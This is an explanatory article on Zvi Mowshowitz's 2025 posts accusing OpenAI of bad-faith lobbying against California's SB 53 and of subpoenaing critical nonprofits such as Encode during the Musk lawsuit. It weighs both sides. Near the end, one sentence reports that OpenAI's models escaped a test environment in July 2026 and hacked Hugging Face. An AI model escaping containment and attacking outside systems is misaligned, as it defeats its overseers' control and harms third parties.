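# Zvi Mowshowitz on OpenAI's subpoenas of advocates and its political lobbying (2025)

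## What did Mowshowitz write, and what was the dispute about?

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer who publishes five or more long posts a week about artificial intelligence in his newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*. The podcast Cognitive Revolution introduced him in *Pick Your Poison* as "the closest thing the field has to a running chronicle". He also writes a numbered series on OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In two instalments from autumn 2025, *OpenAI #14* and *OpenAI #15*, he accused OpenAI of lobbying in bad faith against SB 53, a California AI safety bill, and of using its lawsuit with Elon Musk to pressure nonprofits that had criticised the company.

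That summer, OpenAI needed two state attorneys general to let it change its corporate structure, was fighting Musk in federal court, and was lobbying over SB 53 in Sacramento. The same people repeatedly opposed it. Encode, an AI policy nonprofit with three full-time staff, had objected to the new structure, filed a brief in Musk's case and campaigned for the bill. Mowshowitz thought people who worry about AI would naturally do this. OpenAI's executives suspected that somebody was coordinating and funding the opposition.

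### The restructuring

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a fixed cap, anything above the cap went to the nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. By the autumn of 2024 the company was considering replacing this structure. Under the plan OpenAI (2025) described in a court filing of 9 April, the subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation, which has ordinary shareholders but also a stated public mission, and the nonprofit would exchange its claim on the profits for shares. The company argued that it needed the change to raise capital. Training GPT-4 had taken 67 times as much computing power as GPT-3, and recent investors had insisted on terms that let them hold back money, or reclaim it with interest, if OpenAI failed to simplify its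 structure.

OpenAI objected to the word "conversion" because the nonprofit would survive and, its lawyers wrote, would be one of the best-resourced in history. Critics cared more about what the nonprofit would give up. *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, described how the nonprofit would change from an active manager to a shareholder with the power to hire and fire, and noted that legal scholars could not find a single case of a court enforcing a Delaware public benefit corporation's mission. Mowshowitz more bluntly called the change "one of the biggest thefts in human history", because in his view the company was taking most of the nonprofit's control and most of a stake worth hundreds of billions of dollars. He does not show the arithmetic in either post. Both sides could be partly right, since a charity can end up very rich and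 still have been paid too little for what it gave up.

The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, could each block the plan, so opponents appealed to them. Emily Shugerman of the SF Standard, whom Mowshowitz quotes, reported that Encode, the San Francisco Foundation and Latino Prosperity organised open letters to California's attorney general. The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity helped write a state bill that would have stopped the change, but the assemblymember who introduced it gutted it less than a month later. OpenAI completed the restructuring in late October 2025. Mowshowitz noted at the time that its investors could now earn uncapped profits.

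### Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's counterclaims

Musk helped found OpenAI, left its board in February 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in March 2023. He sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, dropped the case in June on the day before a hearing, and two months later filed a federal suit, which came to include claims ranging from breach of charitable trust to racketeering. In November 2024 he asked the judge to halt the restructuring while the case went on, and the judge refused on 4 March 2025. Mowshowitz writes that the judge ruled that the objections to the restructuring "absolutely have merit", with Musk's standing (his right to sue) as the main doubt. This overstates the order, which denied Musk's request in full and left the underlying claims for a trial that produced no verdict until 2026.

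On 10 February, while the judge was still considering the request, Musk's lawyer sent OpenAI's board a letter on behalf of a group of investors, offering $97.375 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The board unanimously rejected the offer four days later. On 9 April OpenAI responded to the lawsuit with counterclaims against Musk, accusing him of a campaign of harassment and calling the offer a "sham bid". Its lawyers wrote that the letter included no evidence of financing, and that the bidders said they had based the price partly on projections OpenAI had never given them. They also wrote that one backer, Ron Baron, had committed only $5 million and had suggested on television that the point was to get "behind the wall" at OpenAI. They traced the price to a character called 974 Praf in an Iain Banks novel. This is one litigant's account of another, but Baron's remarks, if OpenAI reports them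 fairly, are hard to reconcile with a serious bid.

In April, OpenAI listed the actions Musk himself had taken against it: press attacks, posts to his more than 200 million followers, a demand for corporate records, lawsuits, letters to the attorneys general, and his bid. But the company also saw him behind other people's objections. Its defense of the restructuring to California's attorney general was nominally a response to a coalition of California groups, yet it named Musk nearly twenty times. *What OpenAI told California's attorney general* describes the repetition as an apparent attempt to discredit critics by tying them to him.

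The counterclaims gave OpenAI's lawyers a reason to look for such ties. American court procedure let them do so through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which the parties gather evidence from each other and from outsiders. A subpoena is a legal demand that someone hand over documents or testify, and OpenAI's own lawyers issued the ones in this case. An amicus ("friend of the court") brief is a filing that gives the judge the views of someone who is not a party to the case.

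Encode had filed an amicus brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. In a statement that Mowshowitz reprints, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later argued that a third party that inserts itself into a lawsuit must expect standard legal process. Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and then campaigned against the restructuring, replied that Encode had never become a party. It had addressed one question, whether stopping the restructuring would serve the public interest, and Delaware's attorney general had filed an amicus brief too. Neither point settles much, because a litigant can subpoena an outsider who has filed nothing, as long as the request is for evidence that bears on the case. The harder argument is over what OpenAI asked for.

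### SB 53

SB 53 puts its main duties on what it calls large frontier developers. A frontier developer trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large one also had, together with its affiliates, gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and mitigate potentially catastrophic risks (Fortune, 2026). The law also requires developers to report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers.

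Mowshowitz mistakenly wrote that the bill covered only companies that spent at least $500 million on training compute. A reader corrected him in the comments on his newsletter by quoting the definition, which uses revenue instead. Mowshowitz was arguing that OpenAI should not have invoked the burden on small developers, and the revenue test supports that argument about as well. Oddly, as the same reader noticed, under this test a lab that spends heavily on training but sells little would not have the duties of a large developer.

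The bill was already a compromise when OpenAI wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom about it. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes at length, recalled that an earlier version would have required third parties to verify companies' safety claims from 2030. Legislators removed that requirement. Mowshowitz endorsed the bill in his weekly column *AI #133*.

### When it happened

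| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 April | OpenAI files its counterclaims against Musk and xAI |
| Summer | A sheriff's deputy serves OpenAI's subpoena on Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, at home |
| August | Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and others launch the super PAC Leading the Future |
| 1 September | Brundage publicly attacks OpenAI's letter to Newsom |
| Early September | The attorneys general of California and Delaware write to OpenAI about safety |
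| About 5–11 September | Mowshowitz publishes *OpenAI #14* |
| Late September | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| 10 October | Calvin's public accusation reaches the press |
| 13 October | Mowshowitz publishes *OpenAI #15* |
| Late October | OpenAI completes its restructuring |

*OpenAI #14* came out in September, though people sometimes date it to October. It discusses an OpenAI announcement of 2 September as recent news, and *AI #133* lists it among that week's posts. The *AI* column is weekly, and the audio feed *LessWrong posts by zvi* dates number 137 to 9 October, which puts number 133 on 11 September. The same feed dates *OpenAI #15* to 13 October, which fits that post's opening words, "A little over a month ago".

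### The September post

Mowshowitz's posts alternate long quotations with his own comments, so readers can easily credit him with someone else's words. In *OpenAI #14*, much of the detailed criticism of the Newsom letter is Brundage's, and nearly all the information about the subpoenas comes from Shugerman.

Mowshowitz starts with OpenAI's lobbying record. Earlier in 2025, he writes, the company sent the federal government a set of proposals that framed AI as a race against the Chinese Communist Party, asked for immunity from all AI regulation and demanded free use of copyrighted material for training. He grants that the proposals included some sensible ideas, such as one on electricity transmission. He also cites a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had lobbied to remove meaningful requirements for foundation models from the EU's AI Act, and recalls that OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, SB 53's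 predecessor, "both reasonably and unreasonably". He then turns to a letter to Newsom from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, which asked California to accept other regulatory commitments in place of its own rules. He considers the letter substantially worse than OpenAI's earlier lobbying.

The middle of the post is about paranoia at OpenAI. Mowshowitz acknowledges that the company has competitors who dislike it and that Musk's suits are often weak, but he insists that other complaints against it have merit and that a person can fear AI without being hostile to OpenAI or taking a competitor's money. Shugerman had reported that OpenAI was demanding evidence from Encode of any links to Musk. Encode and LASST, a legal advocacy group that OpenAI also suspected, said they had never taken Musk's money or spoken to him, and both had publicly criticised his companies. Encode had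 recently complained to the Federal Trade Commission about xAI and nonconsensual nude images.

OpenAI had a stronger point about Anthropic, a competing lab. Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, two philanthropists whose funding of advocacy interested OpenAI, were Anthropic investors. Mowshowitz answered that the regulation Moskovitz's money supports would mostly hurt Anthropic's business. That is a reasonable reply about motive, but OpenAI could still fairly point out the investments, although using subpoenas to ask about them is harder to justify.

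Mowshowitz guesses that OpenAI's leaders were more likely lying about a conspiracy than sincerely believing in one, and he says he hopes so, since believing it would be worse. He has no inside evidence for this and relies on Lehane's past. He says Lehane coined the phrase "vast right-wing conspiracy" in the 1990s to dismiss the allegations about Bill Clinton and Monica Lewinsky, a claim he repeats in October. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *OpenAI #15* checked the sources and found that Hillary Clinton had used the phrase in a 1998 interview. Lehane's memo on the subject dates from July 1995, before the Lewinsky affair began, and does not contain the phrase. The post also links Lehane to Leading the Future, as further evidence of the same way of thinking.

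The rest of the post is about ChatGPT's safety and users' privacy. After a teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide, both following long conversations with ChatGPT, the two attorneys general told OpenAI that the deaths were "unacceptable" and that its safety work was not where it needed to be. OpenAI promised parental controls within a month, including alerts to parents when a teenager seemed to be in acute distress. Mowshowitz liked the controls but distrusted the alerts. He objected more strongly to OpenAI scanning chats for threats to other people and possibly referring them to the police, when it had recently argued that conversations with an AI deserve legal privilege.

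### The October post

Calvin felt free to tell his story once SB 53 was signed. Sharon Goldman (2025) reported on 10 October, in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, that he was accusing OpenAI of intimidation. Kwon publicly defended OpenAI and released the text of its demands. *OpenAI #15* reprints both men's statements with running commentary.

In September, Mowshowitz had understood the subpoena to be about supposed links to Musk and to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. He disliked it, but he could see how a company that feared such links might send it. After learning that it also covered Encode's work on SB 53, he wrote that he could no longer sympathize with OpenAI's perspective.

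### His view of OpenAI

In September, Mowshowitz had called himself "relatively well-inclined towards OpenAI" among people worried about AI, and had disputed a claim that such people hate the company almost universally. He thought Meta, xAI and every major Chinese lab were worse than OpenAI, and only Anthropic and Google were not. He rated OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, above most plausible replacements, and said he would expect the company to behave less responsibly under Brockman, board chairman Bret Taylor or applications chief Fidji Simo. His approval was only relative, though, and he also kept a regular section on the company called "The Mask Comes Off".

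Mowshowitz said that the events of that summer had moved his view of OpenAI "importantly downward", and that the company was steadily becoming more of a bad faith actor in public. A month later he still credited it with doing many things better than he would expect of a typical competitor. He wrote that he would be "something like 50% less concerned" about the incident if Altman himself promptly admitted that the lawyers had overstepped, apologised and took steps to prevent a repeat, even if Lehane kept his job.

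## Did OpenAI lobby against SB 53 in bad faith?

Mowshowitz's charge rests mainly on a three-page letter that Chris Lehane sent Governor Newsom on 11 August 2025, when SB 53 had passed the Senate and was before the Assembly. The letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), never mentions the bill, but in one bolded sentence Lehane asks California to treat frontier developers as compliant with "its state requirements" once they meet either of two conditions.

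Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could qualify by signing "a parallel regulatory framework like the CoP", the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which makers of general-purpose AI models can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It could also qualify by entering into a "safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency. Lehane's example was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates frontier models for capabilities that matter to national security. OpenAI had announced a week earlier that it would sign the Code and had already committed to working with CAISI, so it was about to qualify both ways.

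### A company that signs and publishes nothing

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue has trained a model above the law's computing threshold. It signs an agreement letting CAISI test whether the model can help with biological weapons, and publishes nothing.

This company would be breaking the law that Newsom signed, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law requires it to publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year, and explain any material change within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators took part. It must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident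 poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Safety staff must have an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and protection from retaliation, and each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million, according to the legislative analysis in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

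Under Lehane's proposal, California would treat the company as having met all these duties. Lehane made no exception for the whistleblower rules, though they protect employees and have little to do with duplicated paperwork. The company would have escaped even more in August, when the bill still required independent audits from 2030, covered contractors as whistleblowers and set a maximum penalty of $10 million.

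Signing the Code would have left a company with far more obligations than a federal agreement would. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* explains that signatories must develop safety frameworks and model cards (documents describing a model and its testing) but need not publish them in full. *The Safe Harbor Trap* (nomadsvagabonds, 2025), an essay that Mowshowitz cites, points out that federal agreements are often just voluntary arrangements for specific tests.

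| | SB 53 as signed | EU Code of Practice | CAISI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | State law | Voluntary way to show compliance with a binding EU law | Voluntary |
| Main duty | Write, publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | Write a safety framework and model cards | Let the agency run particular tests |
| What the public sees | The framework and a report on each new model, with redactions | Not necessarily the full documents | Possibly nothing |
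| What California can do about a breach | Seek up to $1 million per violation | Nothing under the Code itself | Nothing under the agreement itself |

### Were Lehane's arguments wrong?

Mowshowitz first objected that signing is not the same as complying, so California would be accepting "lip service" to the Code. Lehane's wording supports him, and it was deliberate, since OpenAI (2025) used the same test in a post about the letter the next day. Elsewhere both texts mention companies adhering to these frameworks, so a generous reader could take "sign" to mean "sign and then comply with". That reading helps OpenAI's case on the Code but does little for it on a CAISI agreement, because a company can comply fully with one and still tell the public nothing.

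Mowshowitz and Brundage both objected that Lehane was treating different things as equivalent. Brundage called the Code "imperfect but real regulation" and the federal agreement a deal to "do some tests sometimes with a friendly government agency". He added that SB 53 was stronger than the Code on transparency, and that OpenAI could easily have discussed this if it wanted a distinctly Californian approach. Lehane's claim about the Code was more careful than his critics allowed. He wrote that it created requirements "similar to many being contemplated in California", which is fair. But he was wrong to treat meeting similar requirements as full compliance, and to treat a testing agreement the same way.

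Lehane also asked the state to spare small developers the costs that large companies can bear, which the bill already did. In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had added a revenue threshold of $100 million to the existing computing threshold, expressly to avoid burdening startups, and legislators later raised it to $500 million. Developers below the revenue threshold but above the computing threshold must still report incidents and publish a basic report with details such as the model's release date and intended uses. Mowshowitz wrongly thought that these developers were not covered at all, and he mistook the revenue threshold for one on training spending. He may have been thinking of SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, which did use a training cost threshold of $100 million.

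Few startups would have even the lighter duties. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said that companies above the computing threshold spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training, according to the floor analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

The timing of the amendments helps Lehane's case a little. Mowshowitz dismissed the talk of burdens partly because the outside audits were "entirely gone", but they were still in the bill when Lehane wrote. The San Francisco Public Press dates the two rounds of amendments that weakened the bill to 29 August and 5 September.

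Lehane's letter said he did not want "smaller developers and startups" to face "a liability regime that pushes them out of California". He did not suggest that OpenAI would leave. Critics misread the passage, with Mowshowitz writing of "Obvious Nonsense threats" that people would withdraw from the state and Brundage of "vague implied threats" to pull out. Lehane's worry was nonetheless misplaced, because SB 53 dealt with transparency and, unlike SB 1047, did not make companies liable for catastrophic harm. In August 2024, OpenAI's Jason Kwon had written that SB 1047 could slow progress and cause companies to leave, according to techyes' *OpenAI exec says California's AI safety bill might slow progress*. Readers who remembered that warning might easily have read it into Lehane's letter.

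Two of Lehane's other arguments were irrelevant to SB 53. He wrote that national bodies can do testing that "a state simply cannot do", including tests that need sensitive information. As nomadsvagabonds concedes, this is partly true. But SB 53 requires companies to publish their safety practices and report incidents; it does not require California to test models. Lehane also warned against "a California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation", after the 1970 law that many people blame for making housing hard to build. SB 53 has no equivalent to CEQA's environmental reviews of individual projects, which opponents can challenge in court.

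Mowshowitz was right that Lehane misquoted OpenAI's mission. Lehane described a nonprofit "dedicated to building AI that benefits all of humanity", but the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Mowshowitz cares about the difference because not building AGI might be the best way to ensure this. Brundage noted that OpenAI was in court over mission creep and had every reason to get the wording right. Still, the misquotation is weak evidence about whether Lehane was being honest about SB 53.

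### Did OpenAI oppose the bill?

In October, Kwon answered the critics in statements that Mowshowitz reprinted. "We did not oppose SB53; we provided comments for harmonization with other standards," he said. Mowshowitz replied, "You opposed SB 53. What are you even talking about." Nathan Calvin of Encode, which sponsored the bill, wrote that the letter proposed waiving all of SB 53's requirements for any company doing evaluation work with the federal government.

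The official record supports Kwon. The Assembly committee's analysis of 11 September does not list OpenAI among the bill's opponents or under "oppose unless amended". The listed opponents include the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, while the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a trade group, appear under "oppose unless amended".

Journalists disagreed on how to describe OpenAI's position. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* put OpenAI among the bill's opponents, and GovTech, citing the letter, counted it among the "most vocal". Fortune (2025) wrote only that OpenAI "did not endorse the bill". Becker's Hospital Review's *California enacts 1st US law requiring AI safety disclosures* repeated a Politico report that it "did not publicly oppose" the measure. These descriptions can be reconciled because OpenAI registered no opposition but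 asked the governor for something that would have made the bill ineffective.

The word "harmonization" obscures this. As nomadsvagabonds explains, harmonizing two sets of rules means aligning definitions and removing duplicate paperwork while each authority can still enforce its own. Under a substitution, obeying one set excuses a company from the other. (The essay is not a reliable source for Lehane's letter, because the passages it puts in quotation marks do not match his text.) Lehane asked for a substitution, and on easier terms than usual, since signing a testing agreement would have been enough. A bill that its main targets could escape this way would have done very little. In substance, OpenAI's position was "oppose unless amended", with an amendment that would have removed most of the bill's force.

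Lehane claimed that OpenAI had "worked to improve SB 53" and that the final version offered "a clearer path to harmonize California's standards with federal ones". Calvin says he laughed out loud when he read the first part. The second part is true, because the signed law lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's, or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead. The developer complies with California's law only to the extent that it meets that standard, and failing to meet it violates California law. If the federal rules stop being equivalent, the office must revoke the designation.

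The clause is much narrower than what Lehane requested. It covers only incident reporting and does not mention the EU Code. The company in the example would gain nothing from it, because an agreement between one firm and an agency is not a law, a regulation or, on any ordinary reading, a guidance document. Even a designated federal rule would not remove the duty to publish a framework. Newsom accepted the aim of avoiding duplicate rules but not Lehane's terms. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) called the clause a "compliance pathway" for incident reporting and said that any later alignment should keep "the high bar established by SB 53".

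OpenAI may have helped get the clause added. The floor analysis of the 2 September version does not list it, but the committee's analysis of the 5 September version does, so legislators probably added it about three and a half weeks after the letter. Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that these amendments came out of discussions among the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. When the paper asked who was behind particular edits, Wiener's staff said they could not answer. Negotiations in the same weeks also removed the audits and cut the maximum penalty by 90%, so the claim to have improved the bill is hard to judge without knowing which changes OpenAI wanted.

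### Did Lehane know better?

To argue in bad faith, and not just poorly, Lehane would have had to know that his arguments were misleading or want something other than what he professed. Mowshowitz infers bad faith from how the letter differs from the texts of the Code and SB 53. He writes that anyone who reads both can see that one does not substitute for the other. OpenAI was about to sign the Code, so somebody at the company had presumably read it closely.

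Brundage's explanation is partly at odds with this. He thought the letter was "clearly not written by people who know what they're talking about", which would mean they misunderstood the bill rather than lied about it. But he still suspected that OpenAI's real strategy was to "make number of bills go down", because it professed to want federal leadership but had never set out coherent principles for federal AI legislation.

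OpenAI's earlier lobbying over the EU's AI Act and SB 1047 fits the suspicion of bad faith. So do its proposals for the federal AI Action Plan. If Mowshowitz describes them fairly, OpenAI was offering California federal rules as an alternative to SB 53 while asking the federal government not to impose any. But Kwon had already argued in 2024 that AI rules should be federal, and a company that keeps making the same self-interested argument may well believe it. OpenAI also published the letter, so anyone could compare it with the bill. None of this shows what Lehane thought, because bad faith would look much the same from outside as an ambitious opening bid by a lobbyist who had not studied the details.

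Kwon's October statement is harder to excuse, because critics had by then spent weeks explaining what the letter would do, and he still called it "comments for harmonization". His denial is defensible only as a statement about formal positions, and most readers would not have taken it that way.

OpenAI has since changed its public stance. In August 2026 it backed SB 53 and asked California to go further, with mandatory monitoring of models during training and stronger cybersecurity, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A week later it wrote to Newsom about a child-safety bill, and this time the subject line of its letter, *Senate Bill 1119* (2026), gave the bill's number and the word "SUPPORT". In September it endorsed four California bills, including one that requires independent risk assessments similar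 to the audits legislators had cut from SB 53 (Nair, 2026). Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, the firms Lehane had wanted to shield. But in July 2026 OpenAI's own models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. This gave OpenAI a new reason to want regulation, so its change of position is weak evidence about what Lehane believed a year earlier.

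## What did the subpoenas demand, and were they justified?

In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the Assembly, OpenAI's lawyers demanded every document that Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, had about the bill. Krietzberg reported in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (2025) that they issued two subpoenas, one to Encode and one to Nathan Calvin personally. Calvin writes that he and his wife were sitting down to dinner on a Tuesday night when a sheriff's deputy knocked on the door. Field reported in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (2025) that Calvin was so surprised he fist-bumped the deputy and wished him a good night.

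Jason Kwon gave a more ordinary explanation, saying that the outside law firm had used its usual vendor, that deputies often work part-time as process servers, and that somebody had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. Calvin's surprise is hard to reconcile with such a call, and Kwon's account was secondhand. The use of a deputy probably matters less than it seemed to, because federal rules require somebody to deliver a subpoena to the person it names. Calvin's stronger complaint is that OpenAI didn't need to name him, since it could ask about Encode's funders and any contact with Musk through the subpoena it sent to Encode's corporate address.

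### Who else received one

By mid-October, OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). Field named the nonprofits, and she and Michael Page, the former litigator, described some of the demands.

| Nonprofit | Its work on OpenAI or AI | Some of what OpenAI wanted |
|---|---|---|
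| Encode | Brief in Musk's case, open letters, SB 53 | Everything on SB 53 and on OpenAI's governance |
| The Midas Project | *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report; an open letter | All funders; everything on OpenAI's governance |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) | Letter against the restructuring | Everything on SB 1047 and on AB 501, a bill that might have blocked the restructuring |
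| Ekō | Petition against the restructuring | Everything on OpenAI's governance |
| San Francisco Foundation | Open letter to California's attorney general | Ties to Musk and Meta; everything on OpenAI's structure |
| Future of Life Institute | Campaigns on large-scale AI risks | "Quite broad" requests, according to its executive director |
| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) | Helped write a bill to stop the restructuring | Funding and ties to Musk |

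Only Encode appears to have filed anything in Musk's case, and Page confirmed that LASST, the Midas Project and Ekō had not. Kwon first defended the subpoenas by saying that Encode had inserted itself into the lawsuit, but that could not explain most of them. He then said that several groups had run campaigns "backing" Musk's opposition to the restructuring, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was paying for them.

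Tyler Johnston founded the Midas Project and is its only employee. On the evening of 19 August, while he was travelling in California, his roommate messaged him that a man was at their door with legal documents. The man was a process server from an Oklahoma firm called Smoking Gun Investigations. Johnston then received two 15-page subpoenas by email, one for himself and one for the organisation. He said he would happily have told OpenAI that Musk did not fund him. He also said the group's tax filing already showed income of less than $75,000 the previous year.

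Johnston said that full compliance would, in effect, have given OpenAI a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group, the Midas Project, had spoken to about the restructuring. Some former employees had talked to the group in confidence. Johnston found a lawyer, learned that he did not have to produce everything, and has so far avoided doing so. When he then tried to buy legal insurance, every insurer turned him down, and at least one explicitly cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk.

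### The nine requests

Kwon published the nine requests from Calvin's subpoena to show that they were really about Musk. Five of them cover Musk's part in founding Encode (no. 1), any coordination with him (no. 2), communications with him (no. 3), donations from him (no. 4) and his involvement in an open letter to OpenAI (no. 8). Request 9 covers his February bid and any other attempt to buy OpenAI. In the other three, which mention Musk only in passing or not at all, OpenAI asked for the name of every Encode funder, with amounts and dates (no. 5), and everything Encode had on OpenAI's governance (no. 6) and on SB 53 (no. 7).

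When Mowshowitz wrote *OpenAI #14*, he knew only of the demands Emily Shugerman had reported, which roughly match requests 1 and 3. In *OpenAI #15* he printed all nine requests, with what he called a "brief amateur legal analysis" prepared with help from OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking. He was puzzled that requests 2 and 3 also named Meta. According to court filings described by Fortune (2026), Musk had approached Mark Zuckerberg about financing the bid, though neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed a letter of intent. That explains OpenAI's interest in Meta but gives no reason to suspect Encode.

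Under federal rules, a party to a lawsuit may demand documents that are relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case, and its lawyers must take reasonable steps to avoid unduly burdening outsiders. Advocacy groups can also invoke the First Amendment, which protects the freedom to associate privately. Mowshowitz cites two decisions on this. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger*, the federal appeals court that covers California shielded a ballot campaign's internal messages from its opponents. It held that anyone seeking such messages must show they are highly relevant and unavailable elsewhere, and must tailor the request carefully. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*, the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state.

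Request 4, on donations from Musk, was reasonably justified. In its counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) had accused Musk of harassment and asked the court to stop him, and secret payments to the company's critics could have been evidence of that harassment. On 12 August the judge let the counterclaims proceed, according to Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025). Mowshowitz did not fault OpenAI for asking. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, was more sceptical and told Field that it was "really hard" to see how Musk's funding of nonprofits would be relevant, especially when the links were so speculative. He is right that OpenAI had little evidence of such links, but the request was narrow, and a group that had never dealt with Musk could answer it in a sentence without revealing anything about its other donors.

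Request 7 fails almost every test. It covers "all Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI", with Musk's involvement included only as an example. A request limited to whether Musk had helped Encode with the bill would have been reasonable. As written, the request would cover months of drafts and strategy notes, as well as Calvin's messages to legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Almost none of this could help a court decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission or Musk had harassed the company. But it could have helped OpenAI's lobbyists, who were working on the same bill that month.

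SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, so people inside AI companies may well have spoken to Encode about it. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought they probably included current OpenAI employees who would not want their employer to read their messages. *Perry* would give Encode's internal strategy notes strong protection. Its emails to legislators are a harder case, because legislators were not part of the campaign, but the request has so little to do with the lawsuit that Encode hardly needed the First Amendment to resist it.

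The demand for every funder falls in between. OpenAI could argue that a rival might pay through intermediaries and that asking only about Musk would not reveal this. But it could have asked only about donors with stakes in competitors. Request 6 is harder to defend, since OpenAI already has its own governance records but lacked its critics' private discussion of them. The San Francisco Foundation received a similar demand. Judith Bell, its chief impact officer, called it a "fishing expedition" to find out what the foundation was planning.

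### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI had good reason to worry about Musk. He was suing the company, had bid for its assets and had tried to recruit the head of Meta as a backer. Once OpenAI's lawyers learned of that approach, they could reasonably look for others. Kwon said Encode was among the first outside groups to file in Musk's support and had not fully disclosed its funding. Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI lawyer quoted in The Decoder, wanted to know whether the groups' backers held stakes in competitors "worth billions of dollars".

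It is fair to ask publicly who funds an advocacy group, and groups that demand transparency from companies should expect the question. Page objected to using a subpoena to ask it. He argued that nobody has a general legal right to know who funds their critics. The counterclaims gave OpenAI a right to evidence of harassment by Musk, but only through narrow and well-founded requests. He added that Encode's brief already contained information about who had funded it. Page was not neutral, because he had worked with several of the groups on a letter against the restructuring, which he disclosed. But Bell's account supports him. She says the San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI at a meeting months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

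Kwon also defended the wording. He wrote that lawyers routinely ask for "all" documents, and the two sides then negotiate what the recipient will produce. A practising lawyer who commented on Mowshowitz's newsletter largely agreed. He had recently answered a similarly overbroad subpoena, and he said it was typical that Encode had denied any link to Musk and refused the other requests. He thought OpenAI's lawyers looked overzealous "in a boring, fishing expeditiony way", and that pressing the matter in court would have been a better sign of bad faith.

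OpenAI does not appear to have asked a judge to compel Encode to comply. Encode formally refused to hand anything over, and Calvin told Goldman that OpenAI had not replied. Kwon said that the lawyers' exchanges had been civil and that discovery was now closed. The apparent lack of a motion to compel is the best evidence against the charge of intimidation, since a company determined to crush Encode would have filed one. But if Calvin is right, the negotiation that was supposed to narrow the requests never took place, which weakens Kwon's defence of their wording.

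A subpoena costs its recipient money even if nobody enforces it. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Grimmelmann pointed out that fighting a subpoena can cost as much as complying with it, and that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees. He thought the tactic might suit a fight between companies the size of X and OpenAI but was "really oppressive" against nonprofits.

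Timothy Lee, a journalist, called OpenAI's tactics "scorched-earth" and said that in 20 years of covering such cases he had never heard of a company behaving this way. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, called the phrase "extremely hyperbolic". Mowshowitz thought the phrase was a stretch but gave weight to Lee's experience. Ngo's view of the phrase is more convincing, given that OpenAI dropped the matter when Encode refused. Lee may still be right that the choice of targets was unusual. The lawyer's comment shows that overbroad subpoenas are common, but not that companies commonly send them to several small charities that have criticised them.

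### What the magistrate judge criticised

Calvin wrote that a magistrate judge had "chastised" OpenAI for its conduct in discovery. Mowshowitz went further in his commentary, telling Kwon that the judge had admonished OpenAI for the extent of its inquiries into Encode's possible collaborators, but the ruling was about a different issue.

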